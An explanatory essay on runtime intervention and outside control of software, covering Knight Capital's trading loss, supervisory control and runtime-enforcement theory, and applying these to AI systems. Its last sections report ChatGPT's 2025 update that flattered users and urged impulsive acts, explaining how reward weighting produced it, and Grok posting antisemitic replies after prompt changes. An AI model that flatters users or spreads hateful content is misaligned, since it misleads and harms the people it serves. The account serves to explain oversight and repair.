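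Engineers can change the controller's rules while the program runs. After a database slows down for the first time, they can add a rule for the next time without changing the site's code. They therefore don't have to foresee every situation before the program starts, but the first occurrence still does damage. Adding a rule also changes a running system's configuration, so it can go wrong in the same ways as Cloudflare's settings did.

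The remaining option is for people to deal with whatever the rules miss. This ends the regress because a person can work out a response after the fault has appeared, as Pathfinder's engineers did. But it works only if somebody is available, can find out what is happening, and has a suitable intervention point and enough time.

A language model might take over the planning in this work. Given a description of the site, the latest measurements and a list of possible actions, it could suggest restarting the database even if nobody had written a rule for that. It could still choose only from the listed actions, and its suggestion might be wrong. A controller could first try the plan on a model of the site like Rainbow's and reject it if, say, it left some clients without a server. This check would miss a bad plan that violated none of the constraints someone had written down.

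The objection is therefore right that an automatic controller doesn't remove the need for foresight. But rules outside the program can be written after the program, and people can act without any rule, so the objection doesn't show that the problem has merely moved.

### The timing condition

An intervention prevents harm only if it takes effect first:

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < time until the harm

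In tests by Garlan and colleagues, Rainbow took several seconds to detect a performance problem and several more to fix it. In two videoconferencing scenarios, the adaptation itself took about 2.1 and 2.7 seconds. These delays are short enough for a news site, where a surge of readers can last from a few hours to a couple of days, but they would have been far too long for Pathfinder's deadlines. Garlan and colleagues conclude that their method best suits system-wide repairs and problems that develop over a longer time.

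When people intervene, deciding what to do usually takes the longest. In Cloudflare's December outage, staff took far longer to prepare to reverse the change than the reversal took to spread. Better alarms shorten the time to detect a problem, and faster configuration systems shorten the time for a change to take effect, but neither helps much with diagnosis. Designers can instead delay the harm. Spirit's pause before each new reset did this, as does any automatic response that keeps a system in a tolerable state while people investigate.

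Harm often accumulates gradually, so a late intervention still prevents some of it. The condition then applies to the largest loss the owner can bear. A firm that loses $1 million a minute and can survive a loss of $20 million has 20 minutes to stop the losses.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them and, according to an SEC press release (2013), agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

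The program at fault was a router called SMARS. It received a customer's order, known as the parent, and sent one or more smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. The failure had been building up for years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router named Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent was full. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have gone on sending orders without limit if anything had started it.
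3. In July 2012 programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to begin on 1 August. They meant it to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July a technician installed the new code on the router's servers in stages, but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

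On the morning of 1 August, the flag started the new programme on seven servers, which worked correctly, but it started Power Peg on the eighth. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

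Knight could have detected the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones were coming from.

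Knight's technicians then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. It was reasonable to suspect code on its first day of use, and rolling back is a standard remedy. But orders were still arriving with the flag set, and in the old code that flag started Power Peg, so the seven servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth. A rollback is safe only if the old code can also handle the inputs that the new code was receiving.

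Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute on average. People couldn't have diagnosed a nine-year-old piece of code fast enough to keep the loss small, but they didn't need a diagnosis to stop the router. The SEC criticises Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, any further purchase is wrong, whatever the cause. At the average rate of loss, a controller that applied this rule within ten seconds would have kept the total below $2 million. Automatic halts would sometimes have been false alarms that delayed customers' orders, but Knight could have restarted the router in a few minutes, whereas it couldn't take back four million trades.

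The SEC also says that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Such guidance would have let them decide faster, because they could have acted before they understood the fault.

Knight had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote real prices. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system to prevent the same mistake, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send out wrong orders.

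### Operators who rarely operate

An operator with good alarms and clear guidance still has to be able to do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this harder. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they still leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

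People are bad at monitoring automatic processes. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated observers can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. People also get worse at taking over, because skills fade without use. An operator who has watched an automatic process for years may have become a beginner at running it by hand. She also lacks the detailed knowledge of recent events that she would have had if she had been in control all along.

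Suppose that Znn.com has two overloads a week and its controller handles 99% of them. Its operators then have to deal with about one a year that the controller couldn't manage. If five operators share the shifts, each will face an overload roughly every five years. They may also discover the problem late, because automatic control can hide a developing fault, as Bainbridge pointed out. If a fault gradually slows the servers, the controller can keep adding more, so visitors notice nothing until the site reaches its limit of six servers.

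She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or, where that was impractical, training them on simulators. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies as well as particular responses. The most reliable automatic systems may therefore need the most spending on training, even though their operators seem to have the least to do.

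None of this makes manual control better overall. Without the controller, Znn.com's staff would be well practiced, but its readers would have to wait through a hundred overloads a year. Software operators also have an advantage over the crew of a chemical plant because they can often rehearse on a copy of the real system. Cloudflare practiced this way with its emergency tools in April 2026.

A controller can also take the operator's condition into account. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* extends Rainbow's rule language to represent a person's opportunity, willingness and capability to help. It then models the system, the person and the surroundings as players in a game with an element of chance. If the only operator on duty is busy with another fault, a slower automatic repair may be the better choice. Bainbridge's argument implies that somebody would have to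 keep updating the capability figure, because operators become less capable with every year they do nothing.

### Six levels of intervention

An operator who can only leave a system alone or shut it down has few chances to practise. Herrmann describes six levels of temporary intervention between those extremes, ordered by how much mental effort, especially planning, they require.

| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | At the news site |
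|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the automatic process | Stop a self-parking car until some children have passed | Pause the controller during maintenance |
| 2 | Takes over by hand | Drive through a construction site | Choose the number of servers oneself |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for now | Drive more slowly through beautiful scenery | Accept three-second responses until a surge ends |
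| 4 | Makes such a change to learn from its effect | Raise an alarm's threshold and see whether the alarm was needed | Try a new load limit for one evening |
| 5 | Makes a change for a period in the future | Water the garden less for some days | Allow two extra servers on election night |
| 6 | Changes several processes that affect one another | Delay several household appliances until the sun is out | Postpone backups and video processing together |

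At level 1 the person mainly has to decide when the process should resume. At level 3 she has to predict the effect of a new value, and at level 5 she has to predict it long before she can see the result. Herrmann derived the order of the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and hasn't tested it on users. Some cases may not fit this order. For example, taking over a car at speed is only level 2, but a driver who hasn't been watching the road might find it harder than changing next week's watering.

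The levels partly address Bainbridge's concern. An operator can regularly make small changes while the system is healthy, which preserves some of her skill and teaches her how the controller reacts. Level 2 resembles Bainbridge's advice to run the process by hand now and then.

### Too much trust and too little

Herrmann also wants interventions to correct people's trust in automatic systems so that it matches the systems' actual reliability. Too much trust leads people to overlook errors, which can damage equipment or cause injuries. People who trust a system too little check everything, which adds to their work and lowers overall performance.

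In one of his examples, an automatic system in a factory detects fluctuating pressure in a pump and warns that the pump is about to fail. Such systems often give many false alarms when they are new. The operator gets a spare pump ready, ignores the warning and waits to see whether the old pump fails. She might also raise the threshold for the warning, then check whether the system would still have caught the earlier failures it predicted correctly.

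This works well for a system that is often wrong, but much less well for one that rarely is. If a controller makes one bad decision in a thousand, an operator who checks 50 of its decisions has a 95% chance of finding no mistakes. Her own experience will then lead her to trust it completely. Experiments like the one with the pump are also acceptable only when a failure would do little harm, as in that case, where the operator had a spare.

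According to Herrmann, an interface for intervention should make clear at every moment whether the person or the machine is in control, and it shouldn't make users remember the system's earlier condition. Users should be able to start and end an intervention quickly and, if necessary, undo its effects. The system should also record what they did, so others can judge later whether it was right and whether the same change should become permanent. Knight's monitoring tool would have failed on the second point, because it left staff to remember the limits.

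According to Herrmann, nobody has yet built an interface that does all this, so it is hard to test whether it would help. Laboratory experiments are also difficult because the situations that call for intervention are rare and hard to reproduce.

He adds that a good interface isn't enough if employees are afraid to use it. Many will overrule an automatic decision only if their employer protects or encourages those who do. He suggests, for instance, that employees make their own decision before they see the machine's proposal. Disconnecting a trading system for no good reason also costs the firm money, so a technician is unlikely to disconnect it in the first minute unless her managers have agreed beforehand that she may.

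## What control from outside can and cannot guarantee

Enforcing a rule that the router must never buy more shares than the customer ordered would have stopped Knight Capital's losses, whatever the fault in the router. For some rules, one can prove that a controller outside the program can always enforce them, and for others, that no outside controller can. Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, derives such proofs from a description of the system, while the theory of runtime enforcement, from computer security, assumes almost nothing about the program.

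### Events that a supervisor can block

Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) treats a system as a source of events. A *supervisor* observes the events and can block some of them, but can't make any happen. The theory models only the order of events, not their timing.

Ramadge and Wonham's survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) uses the example of a machine that is idle, working or down. It has four events. *Start* takes it from idle to working, and *finish* takes it back to idle. *Break* takes it from working to down, and *repair* makes it idle again. Suppose that the supervisor can block a start or a repair, but not a finish or a breakdown. Three sets describe the problem:

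- L contains every sequence of events that the machine can produce, including unfinished ones such as a single start.
- K contains the sequences that a requirement permits. If K contains a sequence, it also contains every beginning of that sequence.
- U contains the events that the supervisor can't block, which here are finish and break.

The requirement is *controllable*, in a mathematical sense much narrower than the usual one, if

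KU ∩ L ⊆ K

KU is the set of all permitted sequences with one unblockable event added at the end. The sign ∩ keeps only the sequences that the machine can produce, and ⊆ means that all of these must belong to K. This means that after any permitted sequence, no unblockable event that the machine can produce leads outside the permitted set.

Ramadge and Wonham proved that a supervisor can hold a system to exactly K if and only if K meets this condition and contains at least the empty sequence, in which nothing has happened yet. If the condition holds, no unblockable event can lead outside K, so the supervisor only has to block the blockable events that would. If the condition fails, then after some permitted sequence the system may leave K through an event the supervisor can't block.

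### Enforcing part of a requirement

Suppose the owner wants the machine never to start again after a breakdown. Only a start can break this rule, and the supervisor can block starts, so the supervisor can enforce it.

Suppose she wants at most one breakdown instead. This permits the sequence start, break, repair, start. But the machine is now working, so it may break a second time, and the supervisor can't block that. The requirement isn't controllable, but the supervisor can enforce part of it. To find the largest such part:

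1. Begin with every sequence that contains at most one breakdown.
2. Look for sequences after which an unblockable event could lead outside the set. These are the ones in which the machine has broken down once and is working again.
3. Remove them, along with every longer sequence that begins with one of them.
4. Repeat the search until it finds nothing.

The second search finds nothing here. No start follows a breakdown in the remaining sequences, so the largest enforceable part of "at most one breakdown" is the rule "never start again after a breakdown". If one job in a hundred ends in a breakdown, the machine will finish 99 jobs on average before the supervisor retires it. A less cautious supervisor would let it do more work but couldn't guarantee at most one breakdown.

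Every requirement has a single largest enforceable part. The union of two controllable sets of sequences is also controllable, because an unblockable event can't lead from a sequence in either set to one outside that set. The union of all the controllable sets within K is therefore the largest one. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed that a procedure like the one above finds it in a finite number of steps if L and K can each be described with finitely many states.

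Even the largest part of the allowed behavior that a supervisor can enforce may be useless. For example, a supervisor can guarantee that a machine never breaks down only by never letting it start. Ramadge and Wonham therefore also consider whether the system can always complete its work. In one of their examples, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of one-way doors, and the supervisor can close every door except one. The animals must never be in the same room and must always be able to return to where they began. Locking both in their starting rooms would meet these requirements, but the least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave its room and then shuts the other in until the first returns.

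### Blocking an event before it is too late

A supervisor often has to act well before the event it is meant to prevent. In another of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two machines put parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. Once either of the first two has started on a part, the supervisor can't stop it from finishing and putting the part into the buffer. The supervisor therefore blocks further starts when the number of these two machines at work equals the number of empty places. If the buffer has room for three parts and contains two, and one machine is working, the other has to wait even though one place is still empty.

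A monitor for Knight's router would have needed the same calculation. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, and the router has bought 600 and has orders for another 400 at the exchanges, the monitor must block the next order at once, because it can't stop the exchanges from filling the orders they already have.

The calculations can become very large. Three machines with three states each have 27 combined states, but 20 such machines have about 3.5 billion. Ramadge and Wonham reduce the work by giving each requirement its own small supervisor. For the factory, a single supervisor covering the buffer and the order of repairs needed 96 states. A few simple supervisors, some little more than counters, together had exactly the same effect. This doesn't always work, because two supervisors with conflicting aims can bring a system to a standstill.

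### When some events are unseen

Suppose the supervisor must prevent any start after a breakdown, but observes only the machine's starts and finishes. It can still enforce the rule by blocking further starts after each start until it observes a finish. If the job ends in a breakdown, the supervisor never observes a finish, so the machine stays idle even after it is repaired.

If the supervisor observes only starts, it can't distinguish "start, finish" from "start, break, repair". It should permit another start after a finished job and block one after a breakdown, but it has to make the same decision in both cases, so to be safe it can permit only one start ever.

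A requirement K is *observable* if, whenever two permitted sequences of events look the same to the supervisor, any event that could follow both is either permitted after both or forbidden after both. According to Ramadge and Wonham, a supervisor can hold a system to K exactly when K is both controllable and observable. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) still starts from this result.

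When the supervisor cannot see some events, there may no longer be a single largest enforceable part. Suppose a technician can enter a robot's cage without the supervisor detecting it, and the robot must not start once she is inside. The supervisor can lock the cage and let the robot start, or leave the cage open and keep the robot off. Both options are safe, but each permits something the other prevents, so someone has to choose between them.

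Ramadge and Wonham suggest a stricter condition under which the supervisor can always tell from its observations whether the system is still within K. A single largest set that meets this condition always exists, though enforcing it may forbid more than necessary. They apply this condition to two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, where the supervisor doesn't observe one of the movements between sections. The resulting supervisor makes the second vehicle wait at the station until the first has entered the last section.

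### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Ramadge and Wonham's method requires a description of everything the system can do, which is seldom available for a large program. Schneider asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) what a monitor can enforce without such a description, if it observes each step before the program takes it and can only allow the step or halt the program.

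One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. For a secret file, the monitor could work like this:

```
secret_read = false

before each action:
    if action is a read of the secret file:
        secret_read = true
    if action is a send and secret_read:
        halt the program
```

The monitor needs to store only one fact about the past. It works on any program, including one written by an attacker, as long as it intercepts every read and every send.

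Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Every run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can undo the violation. For example, if a program must not send messages after reading the file, it violates that rule as soon as it sends one.

"Every request is eventually answered" is a *liveness property*, meaning that whatever has happened so far, the program can still go on to satisfy it. It is not a safety property, because a monitor can never be certain of a violation, however long a request has been waiting. Halting the program would only ensure that the answer never came. Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Schneider considers a seller who must serve a customer once she has paid. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything else after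 the payment, but it can't make the program deliver.

Some security requirements can only be checked by comparing different possible runs of a program. Suppose a program reads the secret file and then sends the word "yes". The message reveals something about the file only if the program would have sent a different message for different contents. The monitor observes only the actual run, so it can't determine whether the message leaks anything. The rule against sending anything after reading the file prevents the leak, but it also stops harmless messages.

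### Deadlines and the clock

Adding a deadline turns the requirement about requests into a safety property. "Every request is answered within ten seconds" is violated at a definite moment, when ten seconds have passed without an answer. Schneider's monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. The monitor could enforce a limit of 10,000 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps, but the customer still wouldn't get an answer.

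Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), explained the difference by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those, like a tick of the clock, that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request. A monitor can't enforce this, because the event that violates the rule is a tick.

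They proved that a rule is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions. First, an action the monitor can only observe must never make a violation final. This condition closely resembles Ramadge and Wonham's. Second, a procedure must be able to tell which finite sequences of actions can still lead to an acceptable run. Third, the rule must permit the program to do nothing.

A computer can sometimes check whether a rule is enforceable before engineers build a monitor for it. Basin and colleagues give a procedure for rules that can be expressed with a finite number of states, though it may be very slow. They proved that no general procedure exists for rules that also need an unlimited stack, such as one requiring a program to undo all its actions in reverse order after a failure.

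A controller able to make a delivery itself could meet the deadline. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends Ramadge and Wonham's theory to supervisors that can force some events as well as block others, and shows that a requirement still has a single largest enforceable part. But if the delivery requires a calculation that only the faulty program can do, the controller has nothing to deliver.

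### Suppressing and inserting actions

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker introduced monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), they extended the theory to programs that may run forever. They require that the monitor's output always obeys the rule, and that the monitor doesn't change what a program does if it already obeys the rule. Without the second requirement, a monitor could ensure that every request was answered by always sending an apology, even when the program was about to give a proper answer.

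A transfer between two bank accounts shows what these monitors gain. The rule is that every withdrawal must be followed by a matching deposit:

1. The program withdraws $100 from one account. The monitor holds the withdrawal back but lets the program continue as if it had succeeded.
2. The program deposits $100 in the other account. The transfer is now complete, so the monitor carries out both actions.
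3. If the program crashes before the deposit, the monitor never carries out the withdrawal.

A monitor that can only halt the program couldn't enforce the rule that a deposit must follow every withdrawal. If it let the withdrawal through, the program might crash before the deposit. If it halted the program at the withdrawal, it would also prevent every correct transfer.

Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that this method can enforce *renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is acceptable. The monitor holds back actions between these points and releases them when the run reaches the next one. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as a rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record.

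"Every request is eventually answered" is a renewal property if the program handles one request at a time, because each answer completes a pair. It isn't one if requests overlap. Consider this sequence:

request 1, request 2, answer 1, request 3, answer 2, request 4, answer 3, ...

Suppose every request gets an answer, but after the first request at least one is always waiting. The monitor would hold everything back forever, although the program had done nothing wrong. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point with resources that a program opens and must eventually close.

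Even with one request at a time, the monitor only ensures that no unanswered request gets past it, and doesn't produce any answers itself. This is useful if the requests are the program's own actions, like the withdrawal, but a customer whose request the monitor holds back is still waiting for an answer.

A monitor also can't hold back every kind of action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Some actions have a different effect if they happen later, and the monitor may lack the secret key needed to insert others. Basin and colleagues object that it is unclear how such a monitor would work with a real system. A program that asks to read a file, for example, usually needs the contents before it can continue. They note that Ligatti and a co-author later designed a kind of monitor that receives a program's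 requests and sends results back.

### What the proofs assume

The first assumption is that the monitor observes every relevant event. To enforce the rule about the secret file, an engineer has to identify every way the program could send a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep inside it. Ordinary software makes this easier, because programs usually have to ask the operating system to open a file or use the network. A monitor placed there can check each request with little overhead, whereas one that checked every change in the program's memory would have to act at every machine instruction. But a program might also write the secret into a shared folder from which another program later sends it, and the rule holds only if the engineer has anticipated this.

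Every action must also pass through the monitor before it takes effect, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. Operating systems can usually ensure this by keeping the monitor's memory separate from the program's. Engineers can instead insert the checks into the program's own code before it runs, so that the program can't skip them. Schneider describes prototypes that did this for Intel processors and Java. With this method, engineers have to trust the tool that inserts the checks. A fault in either the operating system or the tool can invalidate the guarantee.

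The monitor must also act in time. If an action has to wait for permission, a slow monitor only delays it. Events that don't wait, such as a clock tick, a breakdown or a trade at an exchange, are harder to handle. The theory allows for them if engineers have correctly listed them as unblockable. If engineers have mistakenly listed one as blockable, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the system they are running.

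Finally, someone has to state the requirement exactly. Ramadge and Wonham acknowledge that they take the requirement, K, as given and don't address how to obtain it. Some requirements are easy to state exactly. "Never buy more than the customer ordered" compares two numbers, and "send nothing after reading this file" refers to two kinds of action.

Guarantees are much harder to give when a system acts in an open environment. Suppose a company wants its software never to mislead customers. Whether a message misleads a customer depends on what she already believes and on facts the software may not have. Any list of forbidden messages will have gaps, for the same reason that McCarthy could never finish listing the requirements for crossing a river by boat. The company can enforce a precise substitute, such as a rule that every price in a message must match the price list. But the guarantee covers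 only that rule, and a message with the right price can still mislead a customer by leaving out a fee.

Permitting only a short list of harmless actions makes the rule exact, but it also blocks some useful work, as happens when a server rejects every unfamiliar request. The loss is small for a machine that needs only four kinds of event, but large for software that has to write a suitable reply to any letter.

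### Carrying control theory over to AI

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) explain why control engineers can't simply apply their usual methods to AI models in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*. Those methods start from an explicit description, such as the equations for how a vehicle responds to its steering. An engineer may be able to use the equations to prove that the vehicle is stable, so that a small disturbance dies away instead of growing. A neural network's behaviour is only implicit in the numbers it learned from data, and most AI models have no equations of this kind.

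Ullrich and colleagues propose "data control", which would sort AI systems into classes by how they behave over time and redefine stability, robustness and sensitivity so that the terms apply to all of them. A common vocabulary would be useful because researchers currently use the same word for different things. In some work on AI, "stability" means that a model stays accurate when its data change, which has little to do with whether a disturbance dies away. But defining a property doesn't show that any particular model has it. Ullrich and colleagues also leave it to future work to make the terms specific for each class, so their proposal is a research programme and doesn't yet offer guarantees like those of Ramadge and Wonham.

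Control theory already helps where a learned controller operates a machine with well-understood physics. Ullrich and colleagues mention predictive safety filters, which use a model of the machine to check an action before it happens and can replace one that might lead to danger. They say such methods don't extend to AI in general. A more widely applicable method is to hand control to a conventional system whenever a measurement crosses a safety threshold, but this limits what the AI can do.

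Supervisory control and runtime enforcement don't require anyone to understand how a model reaches its decisions. An engineer can let L contain every sequence of actions the model could take through its software tools, then work out which of those actions she can block. The rule about the secret file applies to an AI model just as it does to any other program, so developers also try to enforce such rules on AI agents.

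Control from outside cannot guarantee safety when the harm lies in the meaning of a text. A monitor can intercept every answer that a model gives about medicines, but nobody can write an exact rule that separates the dangerous answers from the safe ones. Developers can have another model judge each answer, but the result is an estimate with an error rate, not a proof. If the judge misses one dangerous answer in a hundred, and the model produces 1,000 of them a day, about ten a day will reach users.

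## Changing the behaviour of a deployed AI model

A developer who learns that a language model is giving users harmful or foolish answers usually can't fix the problem by correcting the model's code, because no particular line of code produces those answers. She can still intervene as she would with ordinary software, by changing the text the model receives, adjusting a setting, or replacing the numbers it learned in training. In April 2025, after an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions and then restored an older model, all within about two days.

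### Behaviour learned from data

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, a computer converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation that combine them with the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training. This gives a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It runs the same code whether the text is a recipe or a threat. A polite model and a rude one may differ only in their weights, which usually number in the billions.

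*Controllable AI* (Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues, 2023) describes machine-learning systems as "data defined software". It argues that the knowledge in such a system, and many of its dangers, lie in the model and not in the code. An attacker can corrupt the system's results through a backdoor hidden in the model, even when the code is sound. Installing a new model can also change the system's behaviour without any change to the code.

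This makes it harder still to write responses in advance. A programmer who foresees an error can write a handler for it and specify exactly what the handler does. A developer who foresees a bad answer can only train the model on better ones and then test whether it also gives good answers to questions that weren't in the training data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT:

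1. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text.
2. They train it on ideal responses written by people or by existing models.
3. They give it prompts and rate its responses with several *reward signals*, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
4. They adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

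The developers choose the signals and how much each one counts, but they don't write the resulting behaviour. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the rating and approval for the rest, the honest reply gets the higher rating, 0.80 against 0.58. If correctness counts for only 40%, the flattering reply rates higher, 0.74 against 0.60, and training will make the model more flattering on many other subjects.

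Testing is also less conclusive than for ordinary software. Kieseberg and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning while in use will differ tomorrow from the one engineers tested today. Its versions also become hard to track, and engineers can only return to a version they saved. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by updating ChatGPT in separate releases. In the year after GPT-4o launched, OpenAI released five major updates to it, and it was then the main model in ChatGPT.

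### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model praised users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

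| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous model, which takes about 24 hours |

The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old model first and paying users later on 29 April.

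A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text. The model processes both as one sequence of tokens, so the instructions influence every token of the reply. Developers can change them without retraining the model, and the new wording takes effect as soon as the servers start using it. Willison (2025) compared two versions of one system prompt: the old version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

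Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, suggested at first that the old prompt had caused the trouble. Willison reports that OpenAI later confirmed the phrase about the user's vibe hadn't caused it, and other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt since long before the trouble began. The new prompt was a temporary remedy for a fault in the weights, just as a filter can stop an attack without repairing the program behind it. Nobody could therefore tell where the fault was from the fact that the new prompt helped. OpenAI says the new prompt removed much of the harm, but gives no measurements.

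Willison also compares OpenAI's longer account to a good report on a software outage. One large difference is how long the fault took to notice. Cloudflare's alarms went off within three minutes in December 2025 because its servers were returning errors, which a computer can count. OpenAI needed about two days to conclude that something was wrong, because a flattering answer looks like a successful one. It then changed the prompt within hours.

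OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, as in a staged rollout, and they seemed to like it. These tests used measures such as thumbs-up clicks and users' preferences between answers. OpenAI had trained the updated model on the same kind of feedback, so flattery could improve the test results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good. It has since promised to add such a test and to block releases over behavioural problems even when the measurements look good. It also concedes that some problems will appear only in real use.

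### Instructions that caused the fault

Changes to the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, have repeatedly caused problems. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. The new prompt instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI reversed the change and said that the person had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. After the May incident, xAI published its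 prompts.

Review and publication didn't prevent a worse incident in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code brought old instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They stayed in use for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot.

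To find the cause, xAI's engineers used *ablations*, experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes. They identified three instructions as the main causes. One was to take account of the tone and context of a post, and another was to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI says these two led Grok to match a thread full of hate speech when it should have refused. Neither instruction mentions politics, so someone reading the prompt beforehand could easily have missed the danger. The third, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, was more obviously risky.

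*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to xAI's update of Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, which said that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In its statement, xAI instead blames the old instructions that came back on 7 July. Both changes could have contributed, and outsiders can't test xAI's account without running the same system themselves.

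Faulty instructions are easier to find than faulty weights. Engineers can test a prompt of 20 instructions in 20 experiments by removing a different instruction each time. Testing every pair takes another 190. They can then delete the faulty instructions. But a prompt doesn't control a model precisely. The New York Times tested Grok's answers to political questions and found that xAI's updates had moved more than half of them to the right by 11 July, The Decoder reports. Grok's answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left.

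xAI went on using prompts as a remedy. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a joke that it was called "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a subject, it looked for the opinions of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. Willison quotes the company's announcement that it had changed the prompts to deal with both faults.

Prompts are easy to change, which is useful in an emergency but also lets a bad prompt reach every user, just as bad settings did at Cloudflare. A company that reviews changes to its code should therefore review its prompts just as carefully. The review also has to cover any code that selects the model's instructions, because the fault of 7 July began there.

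### Screening questions and answers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. For language models, the filter is usually a *classifier*, a second model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system refuses the request or stops the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains classifiers using a written set of rules that it calls a constitution. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden text, and the classifier learns from them. To cover a new danger, developers can change the rules and retrain only the classifier.

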